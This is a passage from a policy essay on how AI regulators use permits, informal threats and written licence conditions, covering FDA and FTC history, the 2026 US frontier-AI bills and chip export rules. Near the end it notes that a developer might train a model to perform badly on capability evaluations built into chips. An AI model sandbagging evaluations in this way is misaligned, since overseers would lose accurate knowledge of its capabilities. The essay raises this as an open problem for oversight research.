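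Heim and colleagues ask for "legal obligations", and a cloud company would probably want them too. If it cut off a developer because of an official's hint, the developer could sue for breach of contract. The app store operator in China could at least point to a licence that the apps lacked. A cloud company might act on a hint anyway if it needed something from the same government, such as a power connection for its next data centre. The official would then be using the cloud company's permit to control the developer, who would find it even harder to work out whom to challenge.

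### Wu's defence of threats

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, thinks that informal threats can be an agency's better choice when an industry is changing fast and the facts are "highly unclear and evolving". Most legal writers treat such threats as a sign that an agency's normal procedures have broken down. Wu uses "threat" to mean something like a warning letter, a speech or a private meeting in which the agency tells firms it may act against what they are doing. He doesn't count studies or general guidelines. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) quotes much of Wu's reasoning in order to attack it.

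Wu considers an agency facing a new technology it doesn't yet understand. If the agency makes a rule, it commits itself for a long time based on poor information, and court challenges may create years of uncertainty. If it waits, the industry will settle its habits and business models with nobody representing the public. A threat lets the agency influence firms early, and Wu thinks the agency can usually withdraw a threat that turns out to be wrong. In his words, "The greatest advantage of a threat regime is its speed and flexibility." He adds that firms may prefer threats to getting stuck in formal procedures.

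One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC. Powell told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users, including the freedom to use the applications of their choice, but he made no rule requiring it. The following year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company settled in less than a month, promising to follow Powell's principles and paying $15,000.

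Safety testing for frontier models fits Wu's conditions well. Nobody can be sure which tests will matter in a year, and officials can revise guidance quickly. But a written condition can also adapt to some extent. Clause 7 could require Larkfield to run whichever tests the regulator had published at least 60 days before the application, and Larkfield would still know what it had to do.

Wu says that informal methods are much harder to justify in mature, settled industries, so his defence of them should weaken as the AI industry matures. He would also presume some uses of threats to be abusive, including threats that get round explicit limits set by Congress. He admits that agencies do abuse threats, and that his approach relies on trusting them to represent the public. Brito, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, replies that Powell's speech fails Wu's own test, because courts later found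 that the FCC had no authority to impose such requirements. The limit is less clear for AI, since Congress has neither told agencies to press for safety tests nor forbidden them to.

Brito also thinks that Wu offers a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start making a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary, and American law allows emergency rules. An agency that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to make a good threat, and a threat costs firms money as soon as they obey it. This last objection is serious if the official presses Larkfield to run one particular test. It is less serious if the official only wants to see tests that Larkfield has already run, because that costs the firm little and helps the agency learn.

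Agencies may also be slow to replace threats with binding rules. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) describes how the FDA relied on informal methods when computerised medical devices were new, and still relied on them after computing had changed completely. The FCC, by contrast, later turned its internet principles into binding rules. Cortez would allow threats only as a short step towards binding law. On that view, officials could press for the hospital test this year if they were also working to put it in next year's licences. But if Larkfield and its rivals all run the test, officials may see no need to put it in the licences. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) notes that firms often comply so that officials will lose interest in regulating them.

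Wu's limits are also hard to enforce if nobody outside the meeting knows about the threat. Álvarez Ugarte examined a court's account of how American officials pressed social media companies over users' posts, including posts about Covid-19. Of the 92 events from 2021 in that account, 67 were emails, calls or meetings. He thinks informal pressure can be useful, but wants governments to record and regularly disclose these contacts. Such pressure may become more common in the United States. Walters (2026) argues in *Communicative Administration* that the Supreme Court has tightened its control over agencies' formal powers while the agencies' power to influence people through public communication has grown. This gives officials a motive to use informal methods, but also makes them more likely to use those methods to get round a legal limit.

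Wu's argument has another weakness when the threat involves a permit. He was writing about threats to make a rule or to enforce one. A firm that thinks the agency is wrong can, in Wu's words, "test the threats" by carrying on as before, and the agency must then act. Larkfield can't do that, because it can't sell the new model until it has the licence. The delay costs it money even if the official had no right to ask for the test. Wu's reasoning would justify warning Larkfield that a rule on hospital tests is coming, but it gives much less support to holding up the licence until Larkfield runs a test.

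## The case for conditions written in law

Many lawyers who distrust agency threats would limit the official dealing with Larkfield more strictly. They think a regulator should withhold a permit only on published grounds and under a power the legislature gave it, and should have to give reasons that someone independent can review. The official could still suggest a hospital test, but couldn't delay the licence for lack of one unless a law or a licence condition required the test.

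Most of the argument for writing permit conditions into law is about the abuse of power, but publishing the grounds for permit decisions can also make permits work better, because a predictable regulator has more leverage than an erratic one.

### Noah on arm-twisting

Much of the evidence comes from the FDA. In *The Little Agency That Could*, Noah (2008) calls it "arm-twisting" when an agency threatens a penalty, or withholds a benefit, to get a firm to agree "voluntarily" to something the agency couldn't order. He accepts that this is often just a quicker way to do what Congress authorised, but objects when it takes the agency beyond what the statute allows.

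One of his examples is olestra, a calorie-free fat substitute made by Procter & Gamble. By January 1996, nearly 25 years after first approaching the FDA, the company had spent more than $200 million on olestra, and its patents were days from expiring. The FDA then approved olestra for certain snacks. The regulation only required the agency to review any safety data it received. But in the explanation published with the regulation, the FDA made further studies by the company a condition of approval, and warned that it would treat the approval as void from the start if the company didn't carry them out on schedule. In making this threat, the FDA seemed to ignore the procedure Congress had set for withdrawing approval of a food additive. The company's letter about the studies was dated less than a week before the approval was published, and Noah suspects last-minute bargaining.

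The FDA can also make an offer that a company can't afford to refuse. In 1992, after complaints that AIDS drugs were taking too long to reach patients, it created a faster approval route for drugs for serious illnesses, accepting weaker evidence that a drug worked, such as shrinking tumours instead of longer survival. In return, a company had to accept any limits the FDA thought necessary on who could distribute the drug, submit its advertising in advance, and give up its right to a formal hearing if the agency later withdrew approval. According to Noah, the statute authorised none of these conditions at the time. The FDA answered that companies that objected could use the ordinary route, but its commissioner had estimated that each month of delay cost a company about $10 million on a drug with annual sales of $200 million. The industry never challenged the rules in court, and five years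 later Congress authorised the faster route.

Firms rarely sue, partly because of the delay and partly because they fear the agency. Noah cites a survey, reported by *Forbes* in 1993, in which 84% of respondents had held back possibly justified complaints against the FDA for fear of retaliation. The survey didn't measure whether the FDA actually retaliated, and some members of Congress thought the accusations against the agency rested on anecdotes. Firms that did sue had trouble getting a hearing. When the FDA had sent a company a warning letter and told government buyers to stop dealing with it, the agency would argue that the dispute wasn't yet ready for a court. Noah found only one case in which a judge let a challenge proceed because of such a purchasing freeze. A company that gave in lost its chance to contest the FDA's view of the law.

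Noah would sort conditions by what Congress has said about them. An agency may impose conditions that Congress authorised, such as warning labels on drugs, but not those that Congress ruled out, such as advance approval of drug advertisements. Where Congress has expressed no view, he would at most let the agency and the firm bargain. Congress has expressed no view on the hospital test, so Larkfield and the official could still strike a deal.

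In a later article, *Governance by the Backdoor*, Noah adds that informal pressure does damage even when the agency asks only for things it could have ordered, because the agency skips the steps that let the public, the courts and Congress check its work. Guidance also doesn't bind the agency that issues it, so Larkfield could run the hospital test and then learn that officials now want a different one.

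### The FTC's choice over DoubleClick

Noah wonders whether the FDA could make approval depend on a company limiting its price rises or giving part of its profits to the Republican National Committee. He assumes the agency knows it can't demand either. But regulators do ask for things that have little to do with the permit. The law professors David Hyman and William Kovacic call this "regulatory leveraging", and much of what they describe is linkage. They discuss it in *Regulatory Leveraging*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, and in a longer article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

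In 2007 Google needed clearance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to buy DoubleClick, an online advertising company. The FTC reviews mergers for harm to competition, but it could also investigate how Google handled personal data. Staff in its consumer protection bureau wanted to use the merger review to improve Google's privacy practices. Staff in the competition bureau didn't want a merger case to turn into a privacy case. The FTC decided not to use the review to improve Google's privacy practices, saying in its closing statement that the sole purpose of merger review was to "identify and remedy transactions that harm competition".

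A company with a merger pending wants a quick answer, which gave the FTC a strong bargaining position. The FTC gave up that position even though it had authority over privacy as well as mergers. A water authority that delayed Larkfield's data centre over a hacking test would have a much weaker claim, because it has no authority over software.

Hyman and Kovacic think leveraging is sometimes acceptable. It can settle several disputes at once, and sometimes it is the only solution available. Congress also sometimes invites it by telling an agency to act in the "public interest". But merger reviews rarely reach a court, so an agency's leaders need only persuade themselves that their demands are reasonable. The demands also fall only on firms that need something from the agency. In 2016 the FCC used a merger review to make the cable company Charter accept net neutrality standards that the agency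 had until then been unable to impose through direct regulation. Rivals with no merger pending didn't face that pressure.

Whoever runs the agency next also inherits this power. The Cato article gives the hypothetical example of officials who clear a Google merger only after the company builds a back door into Gmail for the National Security Agency. Similarly, an administration that can delay a model's release until its developer tests it for hacking could also delay it until the developer changes how the model talks about politics.

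Their harshest example is Ally Financial, a lender that was waiting for two bank regulators to approve a change in its legal status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was investigating whether car dealers gave minority borrowers worse terms on loans that Ally financed. Ally paid $100 million to settle, and its former chief executive said the bureau had threatened to derail the approvals. Internal memos confirm that the bureau's staff knew Ally needed the approvals, but they don't prove that the bureau made a threat.

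Hyman and Kovacic want Congress to say when agencies may use this kind of leverage, and they want agencies to explain publicly what they asked for and why. They also want legislators to create fewer permits and give each an expiry date, so that someone has to ask whether the permit is still necessary. They call for reviews of past cases too, because nobody knows how often leveraging happens or how well it works.

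### Who could stop a model under the 2026 proposals

In 2026 American and Australian politicians, and one AI company, proposed laws that would set out some of these powers. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the main terms. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on another bill, whose text was not yet public when Semafor reported on it in September. Two House members, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office outlines in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) covers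 the plan Australia's government announced on 10 November.

| Proposal | Who decides | Test | Challenge or appeal | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | The judge rules before any suspension; presumably the usual appeal after that | A draft, on offer to lawmakers |
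| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court once the order is final | Introduced on 23 July; in committee in September |
| Senate draft | The federal government | That a model is unsafe; Cruz has spoken of biological and nuclear threats | Federal court | No progress by late October |
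| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | That a system could cause catastrophic harm | The usual court review of agency orders, unless the bill limits it | Introduced in July |
| Australian plan | A new regulator, working with the country's AI Safety Institute | Compliance with six safety duties, not yet defined in detail | Not yet settled | Announced; no draft law or start date |

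None of the five had become law by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a floor vote in December. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January will have to start again. The senators had made no progress on their draft by 28 October, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The news aggregator Newsquawk repeated a claim from Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed the draft, but this is weak evidence.

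Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same figures for deaths and damage, so they differ mainly in whom the government has to convince, and when. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must persuade a judge before it can stop anything. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it.

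A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep restricting the model, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. Courts can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but until a final order exists, they can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, it seems no judge would ever rule on whether the evidence justified it.

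Forty-five days is half a quarter, so a provisional order could cost Larkfield $0.75 billion before a judge saw the evidence. An official could use the prospect of such an order to press for a hospital test, much as officials now use delay. But doing so quietly would be harder, because every order must describe the danger and any available remedy, and a copy must go to Congress within three days. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

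The FRONTIER Act also comes close to banning some informal leverage. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict or put conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. Anthropic's draft would similarly bar other agencies from suspending models. But an official who wants the hospital test as a routine precaution isn't claiming that a catastrophe is imminent, so the FRONTIER Act's ban wouldn't apply. Officials could also restrict a model on other grounds, such as keeping it from a foreign rival.

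The House bill would create a new permit too. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire an outside tester licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the tester approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the tester spotted the fault and the developer failed to fix it. Testers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, and no court could find them guilty of wilful misconduct if they met their duties and followed the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations. A tester would therefore have strong reasons to follow advice that isn't law. The official who wants a hospital test could mention it to the tester, who would insist that Larkfield run it.

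The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described the broader draft that the bill came from as the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so much state law.

Anthropic would itself be regulated by the bill it drafted. When the company's chief executive published the underlying proposals in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. But the proposals would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026), so many small rivals would be exempt. A more likely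 benefit to Anthropic is protection from officials. The government restricted two of its models in June, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would probably rather face one judge and a high threshold than an official with unrestricted discretion. However, the draft would also give the government a power it doesn't clearly have now, to block models, and California already uses a similar threshold.

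Anthropic has described the threshold in different ways. In an October letter to California's governor, it said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a "serious risk", which sounds easier to prove than an imminent one. It also opposed requiring developers to build switches that shut down a whole model, and preferred disabling a single AI agent or cutting off a customer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

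Australia's plan is at an earlier stage. Its duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and they include security controls, independent model evaluations, rapid incident reporting and responding to new standards as the technology changes. The government has promised "significant penalties" for breaches. So far the plan looks most like the first version of the Larkfield case, in which the law requires the test and penalizes a firm that skips it.

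### The reply from those who favour discretion

Officials who want more room to act can argue that by the time a danger is imminent, it may be impossible to stop. Suppose Larkfield runs the hospital test and a beginner, helped by the model, breaks in on three of twenty attempts. A real attack might close one hospital for a week and kill four patients, far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could argue that someone might attack many hospitals at once, but would have to show that the risk was impending. If Larkfield hasn't run the test, the Secretary may have no evidence of the risk.

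An emergency power therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test. Anthropic's draft and the House bill both include such a duty, but under the House bill only the largest developers would need a licensed tester. Developers in the next tier, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to commission a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, and those plans might not mention hospitals. Smaller frontier developers would need no plan or audit, but would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

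The complaint that courts are slow applies more to Anthropic's draft than to the House bill, which doesn't involve a judge at the start. Judges can also act within days in an emergency if the government has its evidence ready. But an official with informal leverage can start earlier, while the model is in training and nobody has enough evidence for any order.

The FDA's history gives this side its best examples. Noah cites two major FDA rules that each took more than ten years to make through formal hearings. The agency has also resisted proposals for a general power to order recalls, because it feared that Congress would attach slow procedures. Companies mostly recalled products when asked, knowing that the FDA could go to court or the press. In the early 1970s its chief counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, argued that the agency should treat its statute as a "constitution" and do what public health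 required unless Congress had forbidden it.

The FDA's handling of thalidomide is hard to criticise on its results. The drug causes severe birth defects, but it also helps people with leprosy. When the FDA approved it for them in 1998, it made the manufacturer agree that only registered doctors and pharmacists would supply it, and that patients would use two forms of contraception and take frequent pregnancy tests. Noah doubts that the agency had the legal power to impose these conditions. But few people would have wanted the drug sold without them, and waiting for Congress to act would have kept it from patients.

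But the thalidomide conditions were public and specific, unlike an official's remark to Larkfield. Informal promises also need someone to enforce them. The FDA often got companies to agree to further studies as a condition of approving a drug, but Noah says it did a poor job of enforcing those agreements. In 2007 Congress gave the agency broader authority over such studies.

Written tests can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary must review that figure at least every two years but may only raise it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, those models will fall outside the Act, and the Secretary won't be able to issue an emergency order against them. Anthropic's June proposals started at 10^25. The House bill is more flexible about what developers' safety plans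 must contain, since the Under Secretary must review those requirements every year and can update them after public comment. Congress could make the compute threshold more flexible too by letting the Under Secretary lower it.

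## The case that the leverage is weak and fades

Sceptics doubt that a permit gives officials real power over developers, though both the people who want officials to use permits this way and the lawyers who want to restrain them assume it does. The sceptics expect developers to find substitutes for whatever a regulator withholds, governments to grant the permits anyway, and each new administration to drop the last one's conditions. If they are right, Larkfield can skip the hospital test, or promise to run it and wait for the official to lose interest.

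### Getting round a permit

A firm loses less by ignoring the regulator if it has a substitute for what the regulator controls. The simplest substitute is to use chips in another country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licences for the Commerce Department, had advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice.

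BIS took four years to act against this. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere, that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting in third countries. The requirement applies only above a limit, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS also began requiring licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared that chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Exporters already needed a licence for roughly 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

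Other governments may not want to help. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), by Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, reports that France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI reinforced American dominance by slowing development abroad. Bernabei and her colleagues expect countries that are building their own AI industries, such as Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Singapore, to be wary of a US-led scheme. Such a country could offer Larkfield a site with fewer conditions.

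A buyer who can't get American chips may also turn to another maker. Chinese developers can buy from Huawei, although its chips have generally lagged behind Nvidia's best. American officials already make some allowance for foreign competition. For certain supercomputing and chip-making uses, they consider a license application on its merits if a foreign product outside the controls does the same job, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

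Adapting an open-weight model can replace a whole training run. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download the model and train it further for a new purpose. If a regulator delays Larkfield's licence, Larkfield's customers can adapt an open model instead, and so can a rival that could never have got the chips to train one itself.

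Developers also need less compute each year to reach the same result. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, in two years. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24.

Nobody knows the true rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold in an essay of January 2025. The 6-fold case is therefore fast but not absurd, since the study's data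 end in 2023 and progress may have sped up since. The study measured performance by how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a skill like hacking may fall faster or slower. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs, and these would be less useful to a developer with few chips.

The table shows how long the training would take on 750 H100s, the most that a data centre abroad can provide to Chinese companies before the November rule applies. It assumes that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of that.

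| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in two years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^26 | About 10.5 years |
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | About 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 14 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 3.5 months |

The limit would be a serious obstacle if efficiency did not improve. If efficiency improved 6-fold a year, a company could stay under the limit and still train the model in a little over a quarter. BIS could lower the limit, but it would then have to check many more ordinary customers.

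More efficient training weakens permits to obtain chips more than permits to sell a model. Even if Larkfield can train with fewer chips, it still needs a country's release licence to reach customers there.

### Governments that want to say yes

A scarce permit gives an official little leverage if the official's own government wants every applicant to have one. President Trump promised in July 2025 to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, as CIO Dive reported. An official who then held up an American data centre over a safety test would have to defend the delay to the administration that made that promise.

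Even on exports to China, where American officials have the strongest reasons to refuse, they have moved towards granting licences. Until January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. It then began to consider each application on its merits, provided that the seller met certain conditions. For example, the seller must certify that:

- the sales won't delay any American customer's order;
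- shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of those to American customers;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, to keep banned users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before they leave the country.

A regulator that refuses every application has no leverage, because no firm can get a permit by complying. When BIS became willing to approve applications, it gained a chance to ask for something in return. It expected about 100 more applications a year after the change, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The laboratory condition also shows that officials can make an independent test part of a chip licence, although this one tests the chip and not any model trained on it. A sceptic could still say that the government wanted the sales and added conditions to make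 them respectable.

Agencies within a government may also disagree about how strict to be. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split between agencies. A company that dislikes one agency's request can seek support from another.

India gave way faster than the United States has. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory asking platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also asked them to report within 15 days on what they had done. Start-up founders and investors objected, and within days a minister said the request for permission applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the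 permission requirement but still asked platforms to label unreliable models.

No licensing law backed the permit that the ministry asked companies to seek, so the ministry had little to withhold from a company that ignored the request. The ministry dropped the request after two weeks, too soon to show whether large platforms would have complied. The reversal does show that a government can abandon such a request without a change of power, once the companies it hopes to encourage complain.

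### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to use chip licences to spread security standards around the world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described working with AI companies and foreign governments to put "critical security and trust standards" in place as they built data centres and models.

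BIS sorted countries into three tiers, with different licence requirements for advanced chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). It also began controlling exports of the weights of some of the most advanced closed models, but not open-weight models. Companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures would get access to the best American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

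Data-centre operators could become "validated end users", which would make it easier for them to import chips. From 2026, operators in the middle tier of countries would have needed extensive security measures to run export-controlled models. These measures were mainly meant to protect chips and models from theft or diversion, so Larkfield could have met them without running the hospital test. They were also formal conditions set out in a published regulation.

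BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with a few of its requirements. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the department had only begun to repeal it, although staff had instructions not to enforce it. GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

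The department had difficulty finding a replacement. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026), Reuters' Karen Freifeld called the withdrawal the administration's latest backpedalling. The formal repeal came with the November 2026 rule. BIS then removed the control on model weights and the validated end-user scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

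In the meantime, companies weren't sure which parts of the old rule still mattered, because some parts repeated earlier guidance. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports a claim that the confusion may have let Chinese companies buy advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences. Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. BIS's January 2026 rule had kept a presumption of denial for sales to such subsidiaries, which suggests officials already thought those sales needed a licence.

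The Diffusion Rule shows that putting a condition in a regulation doesn't make it last. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first, so officials can adopt them quickly and the next administration can replace them just as quickly. A condition in a statute would have been harder to drop. The rule can't show whether companies would have accepted security conditions in exchange for chips, since the government never made them choose.

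### The federal data-centre sites

On 14 January 2025, the day after the Diffusion Rule took effect, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), an order to lease federal land for data centres capable of training frontier models. The Defense and Energy Departments would each look for at least three sites, hold a competition, and choose the winners by 30 June. They would then write several safety and security terms into the leases, as far as the law allowed and they judged it to be in the public interest.

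Tenants would have to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including standards for protecting model weights. They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to help it evaluate the national-security and other significant risks of models they developed, ran or stored at the site. Tenants would also work with the government on recurring assessments of the national-security implications of models developed there.

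This was linkage, since the government would have used a lease on land to get access to software. If Larkfield had taken a site, it would have had to cooperate with the institute's evaluations, which might well have included a test like the hospital one. But the order didn't require the model to pass, or require Larkfield to wait for the results before releasing it.

Larkfield could also have avoided these terms by building on private land. Biden set a target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027, and told agencies to speed up the permits. If a winning company had refused to sign the evaluation agreement, the Energy Department would have had to drop the requirement or risk missing that target.

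President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days and before any construction was due to begin. He revoked it in one section of the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which also offered federal land, faster environmental reviews, and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. A project could qualify by committing at least $500 million in capital spending, adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, or meeting one of two broader tests. Trump's order mentions national security several times, but under it the government no longer asks developers to allow safety evaluations of their models in return for these benefits.

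### Chip licences in late 2026

Under the November rule on chip licences, exporters and data centres have to find out who owns their customers. If a data centre won't provide that information, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five newly listed countries without a licence, but the shipments must be reported to BIS.

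These conditions, like those on the H200, cover who gets the chips and where they go, and don't require a developer to test a model. They may also change, because the rule is open for comment until January 2027. WilmerHale also questions the legal basis for controlling remote access. BIS had supported a bill to give it that authority, which suggests it may not have had it already.

The controls have lasted much better than the safety terms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend of expansion since October 2022, with some setbacks. Even when BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. So the American government still has the leverage, and a future administration could use it to ask for model tests. But governments can lose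 a permit power altogether, as Japan's did when it gave up its import controls.

A developer may react to these possibilities without knowing which will happen. If Larkfield thinks there is an even chance that the official's request will disappear before the licensing decision, its expected loss from skipping the hospital test halves, to about $0.22 billion. It would probably still run a test that takes three weeks. But if the official asked it to spend a year rebuilding its data centres to resist theft, Larkfield might do better to wait. A company that started work on the Diffusion Rule's security measures in January 2025 had spent four months on them when the government abandoned the rule, while rivals that hadn't started were no worse off. More companies will wait next time because they have seen this happen.

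But some effects can outlast the policy. If Larkfield has already rebuilt a data centre or found a dangerous flaw in its model, the next administration can't undo that by withdrawing the request.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

People who favour permits reply that the substitutes are worse than sceptics suggest. A foreign data centre usually needs the same chips as an American one and, as Belfield points out, few companies can make them.

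More efficient training also helps the companies with the most chips. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a company that uses 10^26 operations two years from now will train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 today. At 6-fold, the figure is 3.6 × 10^27. A developer using 750 rented chips may catch up with today's best model, but by then the leaders will probably have better ones. A regulator can therefore keep its leverage over a company that wants to stay in front, even as it loses control over who has any particular capability. For example, a model may eventually help someone break into a hospital, but a chip permit gives the hospital time to improve its security.

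Some researchers want to build the permit into the chip so that it has to be renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer seal each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. This processor could check how the chip was being used and prove it to others without revealing the model or the data. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys that make those proofs trustworthy, and could also disable the chip permanently.

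The second processor could also enforce rules, for instance by keeping the chip out of training runs above a certain size unless its owner had a current licence. It could require a software update, perhaps every three months, and stop the chip from working without it. Those updates could carry new rules. The chip's owner, a regulator, or a group of countries acting together could have the power to write the rules.

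Unlike the pesticide makers in Parrillo's study, Larkfield would have to keep coming back to the regulator, because its chips would stop doing large training runs whenever the licence ran out.

The chips might also help show whether Larkfield had run a test, which a cloud company can't easily tell. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could run evaluations during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. But a developer might train its model to do badly on these evaluations, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

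None of this was ready for use when they wrote in April 2025. They were confident that some version was feasible, but thought that early ones might have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules could be. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and Nvidia's system for encrypting work on its chips didn't yet support jobs spread over several, although the company had suggested that its next generation would. Bernabei and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to new kinds of compute regulation was political rather than technical, which looks too optimistic given these unsolved problems.

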